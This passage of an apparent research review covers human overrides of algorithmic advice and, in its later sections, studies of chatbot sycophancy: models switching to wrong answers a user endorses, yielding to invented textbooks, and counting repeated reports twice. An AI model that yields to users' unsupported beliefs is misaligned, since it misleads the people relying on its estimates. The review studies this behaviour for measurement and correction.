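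An AI advisor's users probably differ in skill as much as these judges do, and the advisor can't easily tell how skilled a particular user is. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers found their estimates too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably. The advisor also couldn't identify skilled users by how often they override it or how long they have done their job, since neither distinguished the good judges.

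Overestimating a judge's skill also does more harm than underestimating it. The averages for the two groups imply that the better group handled roughly a fifth of the cases. If only those judges could override the algorithm, the rate of misconduct would be about 0.3 points lower than under the algorithm alone. Letting every judge override it raised the rate by 2.4 points. On these figures, an advisor that knows nothing about its user's skill should hesitate to adopt her overall verdict, though it can still ask for the facts behind it.

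### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared teams that had a score with teams that had none, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a score with the score alone. The meta-analyses of people working with AI also found different results for these two comparisons. The bail judges might also have done worse without their score, though the limited evidence suggests it made little difference. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which giving the court a similar score had little effect on bail decisions or defendants' behaviour. However, according to Grimon and Mills, that trial involved only one judge.

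The comparison with the score alone matters more for deference, and the teams and judges still differ on it. The Colorado teams did at least about as well as a favourable estimate of the score's performance, while the judges did clearly worse than the score.

Knowing what the score contains can't be the whole explanation, because the Colorado workers and the judges both knew. The workers had trained with examples, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whom the law requires them to investigate despite a low score. The judges had trained on the scoring system, and every report listed the facts it used. Yet the judges seem to have counted some facts twice. Being on probation or parole already raises a defendant's score, but among defendants with the same score, both groups of judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or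 parole. A simple points system may give such a fact too little weight, but the judges' use of the listed facts made their decisions slightly worse overall.

Knowing a score's limits can also become an excuse for ignoring it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams could see a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When a score conflicted with their judgment, they said it relied too much on history and lacked context. The score did have these limits, but they applied equally when it matched the workers' judgment. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

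The main factor is probably how easily the worker or judge can tell which information is missing from the score. In the Colorado trial, the score covered the past and the caller described the present, so a worker could easily see what was new. A bail report mixes information that is in the score with information that isn't. For example, the score includes the type of charge but not the description of the alleged crime, and a judge who treats that description as a new reason for alarm will partly double-count what the score already includes. The loan officers who asked for documents that the AI had already processed had a similar problem.

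**Deciding in a group.** The Colorado teams had to agree, so colleagues could object when someone was still upset about the previous day's case. A bail judge decides alone, usually before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. But there is little evidence for this explanation. Larger teams in Colorado seemed to gain slightly more from the score, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The Douglas County workers also met in teams and rarely changed their minds. In Allegheny County, call workers caught many of the faulty scores, although they needed a second person's approval only to dismiss a report with a very high score. Deciding in a group may help, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient.

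**Feedback.** Judges seldom learn how their decisions turn out, since a defendant who is arrested again usually comes before another judge. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that people predicted considerably less accurately in laboratory studies that gave them no immediate feedback. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges about the defendants they released who later got into trouble, but haven't tested this. Such feedback would leave out everyone who behaved well after release and everyone who stayed in jail, so it might only teach judges to be stricter.

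Child-protection workers get somewhat more feedback, because many families are reported more than once. In the Colorado trial, the average child appeared in 2.2 reports. But workers do not see hospital records, and the benefit of the score was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, so there is no sign that they learned as it went on. Feedback may explain why some people are skilled to begin with, but it doesn't seem to explain what happened in Colorado.

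The most convincing explanation is the quality of the extra information. The Colorado workers had a recent account of the particular child, often from someone whose job brings them into contact with children and who has a legal duty to report. Even when second-hand, such an account bears directly on the decision. Much of what the judges had beyond the score, such as whether the defendant had a telephone, was of little use. The better judges' results show that some of it was valuable, but most judges couldn't tell the valuable details from those that were merely noticeable.

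The bail score was also a better substitute for the judges than the child-protection score was for the social workers. The bail score predicted almost exactly what the law told judges to consider, so a judge could improve on it only by predicting better. The child-protection score predicted entry into foster care, which is related to whom a team should visit but isn't the same question. Teams could improve on it by considering who would benefit from a visit, even if they were no better at predicting. Like the workshop owner who knows that a single stoppage would ruin her, they could make a better decision without having more accurate beliefs about what would happen.

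The Colorado teams saw only a number, while the judges also saw a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. The results suggest that the recommendation changed the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows official advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

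An advisor's recommendation can therefore influence its user apart from any information the advisor gives her. To learn what the workshop owner knows, the advisor should first explain its 5% figure and ask what she has seen or heard, and only then recommend anything.

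## Sales planners who adjust a model's forecast

Unlike bail judges, who seldom learn how their decisions turn out, sales planners find out within weeks. In many companies, software forecasts each product's sales from its past sales, and planners then change some of the figures. They usually do so because they have heard something that past sales don't show, such as that a customer is planning a promotion or that a salesperson has lost an account.

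Suppose the workshop owner's advisor forecasts her monthly table sales in the same way, from past sales alone. If a hotel tells her it is about to order 40 tables, she has good reason to change the forecast. She may also want to change it because last month's sales look low to her, but the forecast already includes those sales.

### Which adjustments helped

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. According to an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), three of the companies made drugs, food and household products respectively and forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. Staff from sales, marketing and other departments met to review the software's figures alongside promotional plans, weather forecasts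 and news about customers. This took a lot of time, with the drug company holding 17 such meetings a month and the food company changing 91% of its forecasts, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8% of theirs, but they made more than 26,000 a week.

The adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. The table gives figures from the 2006 version, which counts an adjustment as small if it was below the median size for its company and direction. The last three columns show the median error as a percentage of actual sales, including the error from using the previous period's sales as the forecast.

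| Adjustment | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction | Software's error | Error after adjustment | Error from repeating last sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 14.7% |

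An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as it should be. If the software forecasts 100 tables and the workshop sells 120, any adjusted forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement, but 150 is worse than no change. At the retailer, 51% of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction and another 32% went too far. When planners cut a forecast, they most often moved it in the right direction but not far enough, which always makes the forecast more accurate.

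Percentage errors make upward adjustments look somewhat worse than they are. If the workshop forecasts 150 tables and sells 50, it is off by 100 tables, or 200% of sales. If it forecasts 50 and sells 150, it is off by the same 100 tables, but that is only 67% of sales. However, this can't explain why the retailer's upward adjustments went in the wrong direction so much more often than its downward ones.

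Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism. Motives may also play a part, since the meetings included people whose job was to sell the products. In an earlier study cited by Fildes and colleagues, 92% of forecasters at a large multinational thought office politics influenced their forecasts. A salesperson has little to gain by reporting a lost account, so that report deserves more weight than her claim that a customer is "very interested". Bad news is also often more definite, because an account has either closed or not, whereas a promotion may sell less than expected.

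The companies' data didn't show why planners made each adjustment. Fildes and colleagues used the size of the adjustment to indicate how reliable the planners thought their information was, assuming that people make large changes only when they feel sure. By Bayes' rule, a weak report should lead to a small change, so small adjustments aren't wrong in principle. The problem is probably that many of them weren't based on any report. In laboratory studies, people often adjust forecasts without new information, partly because they see patterns in random ups and downs. When the owner wants to add five tables to the forecast, the advisor should ask what she has heard, and leave the forecast alone if she has heard nothing.

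If the software is bad enough, an adjustment can also help without adding any information the software lacks. When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they reduced the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but they would have done better by using the previous week's sales as the forecast. They may have noticed that the software was slow to react to a fall in sales. A company that credited them with special knowledge of its customers would miss the easier remedy of fixing the software.

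Quick feedback doesn't seem to have taught the planners much. Among the manufacturers, 32% of all adjustments went in the wrong direction, compared with 33% of those made the month after such an error. Fildes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

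Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward ones were again more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

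Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate. An advisor with a record of the owner's past adjustments could do something similar. If she has usually raised forecasts by twice as much as she should have, it can halve her next increase.

### Merchants who overruled a stocking system

A more accurate forecast is useful to a shop only if it leads to better decisions about stock. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) therefore measured profit at a car-parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from certain stores. The retailer's merchants, who decide what to stock, could overrule the software and keep the products.

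The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchants' decision in the rest. Because stores were assigned at random, the difference in profit between the two groups shows the effect of letting merchants decide.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. The software has little sales data for a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits are just reaching the age at which the part wears out. For an old product, the software has years of sales data, and the merchant may be reluctant to give the product up. The experiment covered only products that the software recommended removing, so it can't show whether merchants are good at suggesting products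 to add.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain that found the opposite effect on average. Merchants could change the sales forecast that went into the inventory software, but the software still calculated how much to stock. Allowing these changes increased profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

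Nearly all of the gain came from the fifth of the experiment's 17,476 products that had earned the most in the previous year, according to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. The adjustments reduced profit on some of the less profitable products. The merchants had changed the forecasts for both kinds of product about equally often, but they may have thought harder about the more profitable ones. As in the 2020 experiment, the adjustments helped most with growing products, where they cut the average squared error of the forecasts by more than half, while accuracy hardly changed for established products.

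The two experiments also differed in the products they covered and the decisions the merchants faced, so they don't establish that people should correct a model's inputs and leave the decision to the model. Still, a merchant who changes a forecast has to say how much she thinks will sell, whereas if she keeps a product on the shelf, the company can't tell whether she is acting on a belief about sales, on habit or on loyalty to a supplier.

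The appendix also shows how a person with real knowledge can make forecasts worse. Suppose the model's error is its forecast minus actual sales. When a merchant adds an adjustment to the forecast, the variance of the error changes by

variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the model's errors.

The first term is always positive, because adjustments that vary add noise. The second is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, the variance of the adjustments was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance of the error fell by 1,768.

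If the adjustments had varied just as much but the covariance had been −1,000, the variance would have risen by 361. The merchants would still have known something useful, since their changes would have tended to go in the right direction, but they would have reacted too strongly. A company that applied only 42% of each adjustment (1,000/2,361) would have reduced the variance by 424. The real merchants hardly overreacted. By the same calculation, the company would have done best to apply 87% of each adjustment, which would have been only a tiny improvement over applying them in full.

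### Giving the model the same weight every time

People may react too strongly in one month and too weakly in the next. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) suggest that this happens because people tend to settle on a point between the algorithm's prediction and their own, and to give the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice-weighting.

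Suppose the advisor forecasts that the workshop will sell 100 tables in each of the next five months. In one month, the owner knows about the hotel's order for 40 more and correctly predicts 140. In the other four, she has no extra information but feels optimistic and predicts 120, while actual sales are 100. The table shows the results if she always uses the midpoint between the advisor's forecast and her own.

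| Forecast | Month with the hotel order | Each of the other months | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 100 | 100 | 320 |
| Owner alone | 140 | 120 | 320 |
| Halfway between | 120 | 110 | 160 |
| Advisor's forecast plus the order | 140 | 100 | 0 |
| Actual sales | 140 | 100 | |

In the month of the order, she follows the advisor too much and is 20 tables short. In the other months, she follows it too little and makes ten tables too many. No other constant weight would do better, because trusting the advisor more would worsen the first error and trusting it less would worsen the second. The habit is also hard to notice because going halfway gives her half the average squared error of either forecast alone, so it seems to work.

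In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight relative to their own for every product, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, because participants became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm. The evaluators who could see the main factors behind a loan algorithm's recommendations improved in much the same way. In a third experiment, encouraging participants to stop averaging, and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, reduced the error by 34%.

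In a sentence or two, the owner's advisor could tell her that its forecast of 100 comes from three years of her own sales and includes no orders placed this week, and ask whether she knows of anything else that would change the number.

### Asking only for what the model lacks

The advisor could instead ask the owner for her own forecast and work out what she knows from the difference between the two figures. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares this with a more direct question. In the usual method, a person gives a complete forecast, and the algorithm uses it as one of its inputs. In the proposed method, the person gives only a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it doesn't use.

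People make random errors when they read the sales history, so the advisor can't tell how much of the gap between its forecast and the owner's comes from her news. If the advisor forecasts 100 tables and she forecasts 140, the extra 40 might include 25 for a hotel order and 15 from a misreading. If people were perfectly consistent, the advisor could attribute all 40 to her news, and the two questions would work equally well.

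A simple example shows the size of the problem. Suppose the advisor reads past sales perfectly, and the owner's private news typically moves sales up or down by 20 tables. She typically misreads the sales history by 15 tables and misjudges the effect of her news by 5. (These are standard deviations, and the errors are independent.) If she gives a full forecast, it contains both errors. The advisor then does best by moving about 62% of the way from its own forecast to hers, which leaves a typical error of 12.4 tables. If she gives only the adjustment, the advisor can apply 94% of it, and the typical error falls to 4.9 tables.

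Asking only for the adjustment helps less when the news is hard to judge. If she also misjudged its effect by 15 tables, the typical errors would be 14.6 with a full forecast and 12.0 with the adjustment alone. Ibrahim and colleagues prove in a more general model that the advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's random errors in using public information and shrinks with their errors in using private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

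This method therefore suits a definite order from a customer. It helps less with a rumour that the hotel might refurbish, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the order will come. The advisor then needs to know how likely the order is as well as how large. A 25% chance of an order for 40 tables adds only ten tables to expected sales, although actual sales will almost certainly rise by either nothing or 40. It would make sense for the owner to reserve timber for the order but wait for the hotel's deposit before cutting it.

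The owner must also know what the advisor has already counted. If the hotel orders 40 tables every spring, the April forecast probably includes them, so she shouldn't add them again.

A company with a long record of past adjustments can let an algorithm learn how much weight to give people's judgement. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested a method called Human-Guided Learning, which repeatedly adjusts the weights on human judgement and the model's predictions during training. It was more accurate than several established methods, including letting people adjust the final forecast. Brau and colleagues conclude that the benefit of human judgement depends on how a company combines it with the model. The owner doesn't have enough past adjustments to train such a system, so she will have to rely on a well-chosen question.

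All of these experiments were easier than real planning in one respect, because the students and online workers who took part had no sales target to meet and no customer exaggerating to them in the hope of a discount. Asking the owner a better question can stop her from misreading her sales history, but it can't help her judge whether the hotel's manager is serious.

### Starting from the base rate

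People who forecast elections, strikes and other public events often use a similar method. They start with the base rate (the outside view) and then consider the details of the case (the inside view). Suppose dockworkers threaten a strike that would hold up the owner's timber. If three of the last 20 such threats led to a strike, the base rate is 15%. A docker she knows tells her that the union has started booking halls for strike meetings. If a union is four times as likely to do this before a real strike as before a bluff, the odds of a strike rise from 3:17 to 12:17, a probability of about 41%.

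Someone who began with the docker's story might easily have said 80%, because the story leaves out the 17 threats that came to nothing. Starting with the base rate helps for the same reason that asking for an adjustment instead of a whole forecast does. Both use past cases to set an estimate before anybody considers the news. The hard part is choosing comparable cases. If the owner counts only threats made during a pay dispute, the base rate might be 40%, and the docker's news would then raise the chance to 73%. But if the union books halls in every pay dispute, she would be counting some evidence twice.

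On public questions, an AI advisor has already read much of the news that makes up the inside view. Byun and Wilder, who found that people and GPT-5 tend to make the same errors, also explain how a person can use an AI of unknown quality without risking a worse forecast on average. She first uses her own forecast to predict the AI's answer. She then moves her forecast by a small, fixed fraction of the difference between the AI's actual answer and the one she predicted.

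If the AI is known to have some minimum strength and its errors aren't positively correlated with hers, this difference points towards the truth on average, so a small enough step must help. If the errors are positively correlated, a small step is guaranteed to help only when

shared error < AI's minimum strength × (1 − share of the variation in outcomes that her forecasts explain).

Here shared error is the largest covariance the two parties' errors might have, and strength is the covariance between the AI's signal and the truth. If the AI's strength is at least 10, the shared error must be below 4 when the person's forecasts explain 60% of the variation in outcomes, and below 1 when they explain 90%. The limit on shared error is therefore much lower for a good forecaster than for a poor one.

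Byun and Wilder also tried to make GPT-5 and a smaller version of it more useful by changing their instructions. For example, they asked the AI to predict and correct people's mistakes, or to consider what others might have missed. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task produced negatively correlated errors. On predictions of social science experiments, an instruction to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The AI's own average squared error rose from 0.029 to 0.035, but it became slightly more useful as a second opinion. Combining it cautiously with the human forecasts reduced their average squared error by about 6%, compared with about 3% under the ordinary instruction. (Both figures are relative to human forecasts that the researchers had already rescaled to fit the outcomes as well as possible.)

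On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, the contrarian instruction cut the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 and more than halved the AI's own error, but the combined forecast hardly improved.

Some of the 0.96 correlation may reflect how hard the events were to predict, as well as shared information. If two forecasters who have never met both give every event a chance of about 50%, both will be about 50 points too low whenever an event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated. Sales forecasts have less of this problem because they predict an amount rather than whether an event will happen, but a fall in demand that nobody foresaw would still make everyone's forecast too high.

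An advisor could put the contrarian question to the owner instead of to itself, and ask what might make its forecast of 100 tables too high. Byun and Wilder tested such instructions only on AI models, so it isn't certain that asking a person would help. But planners' news of falling sales has been more reliable than their news of rising sales, and an optimistic owner is less likely to volunteer news of a decline.

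## Chatbots told something by their users

The sales planners decided how far to adjust the software's forecast. When the workshop owner tells a chatbot that a friend of a friend expects her supplier to collapse, the chatbot has to work out how far to adjust its own estimate. Researchers can test how much a model adjusts by comparing its answers with and without the news.

Most of these tests are about sycophancy. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, people prefer answers that agree with them, and the models learn to agree. The ratings support this only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 11 percentage points in one collection, 9 in another and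 less than 2 in the third. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

### Deferring to the user or to the evidence

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer another explanation for sycophancy. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in a conversation, which is often useful. On this view, sycophancy is a fault in that general process.

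They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They added a sentence to each question endorsing the wrong answer that another model found most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or some other source.

The models often switched to the wrong answer no matter who endorsed it. Experts and textbooks swayed them far more often than the user did, and sources described as having better records swayed them more than those with worse ones. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that switched usually chose the source's answer. Still, models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user believed it than when the user attributed it to somebody else. If chatbots treat news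 about suppliers the same way, "I think the supplier is failing" will sway them more than "my friend thinks so", even if only the friend has seen the accounts.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models had the right answer but gave the wrong one to please the user. They told the models in some cases that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would see it and check it against the facts. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. The models used these instructions in a side task where the best choice depended on whether the user would see the response, so they had not simply ignored them. This is evidence against flattery aimed at a particular reader. But training on people's ratings could still have contributed, by teaching the models to agree with the user no matter who reads the answer.

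If models defer to users because they are generally ready to revise their answers, a model that resists its user may resist everyone else too. Shapira and colleagues tested this with a different mix of questions, in half of which the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source endorsed the correct one. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, since it adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases compared with 78%, but it also adopted a credible source's answer in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

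These figures don't show which model has better judgement. On this set of questions, a model that never changed its answer and one that always adopted the suggestion would both get half right. Sonnet 5 followed credible sources so consistently that it must have scored between about 48% and 52%. Opus 5 could have scored from about 23% to 77%, depending on which suggestions it accepted. A low score on such a test doesn't necessarily show poor judgement either, because textbooks are right far more than half the time, and it is reasonable to follow one even when it turns out to be wrong.

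The same trade-off appeared when the researchers tried to make a single model less sycophantic. They used instructions that warned only about the user's opinions, and for two smaller models they also altered the internal activity directly. Changes that reduced a model's deference to users also tended to reduce its use of credible sources (the correlation was 0.87 for the four large models and 0.90 for the two small ones). A developer who measured only sycophancy could therefore think a model had improved when it had become more stubborn.

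To find out whether the two behaviours share machinery inside a model, Shapira and colleagues turned to the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights are public. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. For each weight w, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's loss, which is higher when a given answer is less likely:

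predicted change in loss = −w × (rate at which the loss changes with w)

They averaged this over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user, and looked for weights whose removal would make those answers less likely. After excluding weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, they set the top 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and with new wordings, while reading, factual recall and coding hardly changed. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, although the researchers had used no such examples to choose the weights. When they chose weights again using only examples of deference to credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70%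 to 85% were the same. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights but not all, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other. Repeating the experiment on the larger models would require access to their weights.

### Telling right users from wrong ones

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured how well models distinguish right corrections from wrong ones, which adoption rates alone don't show. They asked seven models questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and kept those that a model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or the right answer if it had been wrong. The user disagreed, repeated the answer, claimed expertise or named a textbook without reporting its contents, but never gave an argument.

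The researchers separated a model's ability to tell the two situations apart from its general readiness to give way. The ability, called sensitivity, is

z(share of right users it gives way to) − z(share of wrong users it gives way to),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose one model gives way to 50% of right users and 7% of wrong ones, while another gives way to 90% and 42%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.5. They are equally good at telling right users from wrong ones, and the second is simply readier to give way.

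| Model | Gave way to wrong users | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | 25% or less | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53% to 81% | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | too close to 100% to estimate |

Llama accepted nearly all corrections, so it would score very well on a test that counted only those. The sensitivity figures may be somewhat too high. Questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder for it, so it may be less confident in those answers and change them more easily without detecting that the user is right.

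Five of the seven models gave way more readily when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real titles could have used them to tell whether the user was right. Four models instead became worse at telling. Forceful wording had much less effect, and the GPT-6 models gave way less often as the wording grew stronger. A workshop owner who insists that her supplier is failing may therefore sway a chatbot less than one who mentions a credit report that the chatbot can't open.

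Basta and colleagues also tried instructing models to change an answer only if an argument or fact held up on re-examination, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none. When users claimed expertise, the instruction cut Llama's rate of conceding to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate for users who were right from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna conceded less often to everyone but got no better at telling who was right. Of the three models tested with the instruction, only Llama got better at this, partly because it had started out conceding to almost everyone.

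### How much of a user's opinion is evidence

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use questions with no answer key to separate updating on an opinion from yielding to the person who holds it. They asked models for probabilities about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it. Each model gave one estimate with no opinion in the prompt, a second after reading that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and a third after the user stated the same belief with "I believe". The change from the first estimate to the second shows how the model responds to an opinion, whoever holds it. Any further change in the third occurs only because the opinion is the user's, and Atwell and colleagues count it as sycophancy.

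They measured the movement in log odds so that shifts from different starting points could be compared. The table gives the results when they asked each model directly for a probability.

| Model | Shift from another person's opinion | Further shift when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.26 | 0.35 |
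| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A further shift of 0.08 would move an estimate of 50% to 52%, and one of 1.16 would move it to 76%. The smallest Llama hardly reacted to other people's opinions but gave a lot of weight to the user's. GPT-4o mini did the reverse, so a test that compared only its first and third estimates would have made it look much more sycophantic than it is.

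This comparison works because the user in these tasks knows no more than the named person. The workshop owner knows far more about her supplier than somebody picked at random, so a model would be right to change its answer more in response to what she says. To apply the method to her, researchers would need to compare her with someone who has the same access to the supplier, such as the owner of a neighbouring workshop that also buys there.

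Atwell and colleagues also check whether a model is consistent with its own figures. They ask it for the outcome's probability before the evidence, and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate it should reach. If a model gives the figures from the original supplier example (5%, 40% and 5%), it should reach about 30%. Suppose it reaches only 20%, then moves to 27% after hearing the owner's opinion. Its error has shrunk, but only because it yielded to that opinion. If it had started at 40% and moved to 47%, its error would have grown.

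The user's opinion generally increased the models' error where they had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it where they had underreacted. Atwell and colleagues regard the reduction as right for the wrong reason, which is fair for the tasks they chose. But the 30% target ignores the owner's opinion, so if she knows something relevant, the measure would count a justified move beyond 30% as a mistake.

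They then trained the smallest Llama on its own most consistent estimates. The further shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the shift for other people's opinions rose from about zero to 0.66. The model still shifted a lot when somebody expressed an opinion, but whose opinion it was mattered much less.

### Hearsay, shared sources and impossible statistics

Other studies test whether models correctly handle particular weaknesses in a report, such as its being second-hand. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and a statement about it, then added a new fact that should make the statement more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the same fact either as something else the model had learned or as something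 "someone said".

The hearsay version moved the estimates less in 13 of 15 configurations (models with particular settings), by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement in the expected direction fell from 25.3 points to 19.9. An ideal reasoner would apply this discount if it thought the speaker's statement was about 79% likely to be true and if a false statement left its estimate unchanged. That could be too much or too little trust in an unnamed person. Jhang's materials specify only the direction in which each fact should move the estimate, not the right amount.

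In seven configurations, hearsay also made estimates more likely to move the wrong way. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of estimates that did so rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. Simple discounting would shrink a movement without reversing it. Random variation between answers might explain some of the reversals, since it can reverse small movements more easily than large ones.

The wording of a second-hand claim also affects how persuasive it is. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, told 18 open models of up to 30 billion parameters false facts, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 different ways. Attributing the belief to "my brother" was among the least persuasive. Citing an authority was among the most persuasive, and so was telling the model to "remember" the fact, even though that adds no evidence for it. These were small models, so larger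 ones may be harder to sway this way.

A model may also recognise which source is better and still not use that knowledge. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had a better record, and then swapped the records. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on which report it chose. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always switched its choice. Clearer instructions helped some models. When two Qwen models had an organised list of the evidence, adding an explicit principle for weighing sources increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 percentage points. An owner who tells a chatbot that her friend has been right about four suppliers out of five should therefore ask how the friend's record changed the chatbot's estimate.

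**Several reports from one source.** A common way to prevent correlation neglect is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, 2026) tested this instruction using an unknown yes-or-no fact and two sources that each gave three reports. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly errors in reports from the same source were correlated, from not at all to completely, and gave the models all the figures needed to calculate the exact answer.

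Suppose the fact is as likely to be true as false, and all six reports say it is true. The table shows what an ideal reasoner would conclude.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Independent reports that each group of three is worth | Exact probability | Counting each source once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 78% | 78% |

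The rough formula for the effective number of reports is close in the middle rows, where it gives 1.9 and 1.4. The instruction is right only in the bottom row, where the three reports are copies. For example, counting a haulage firm once is correct if its three drivers are all repeating what their dispatcher told them, but it discards most of the evidence if each driver has seen the supplier's empty yard.

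When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in every case, and the average squared distance between their estimates and the exact answer rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it exactly in only 165 of 744 cases, and its average squared distance fell by 0.014 because its estimates had been further off before the instruction. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction reduced accuracy when errors were independent and improved it when the reports were copies. Users therefore can't tell whether the instruction helps by checking whether the chatbot obeys it. It would be better to tell the chatbot how each person came to know.

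**Impossible numbers.** Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which colleagues and outside sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Sometimes one source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a margin 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400 customers, when the true width would be about 3.5 points.

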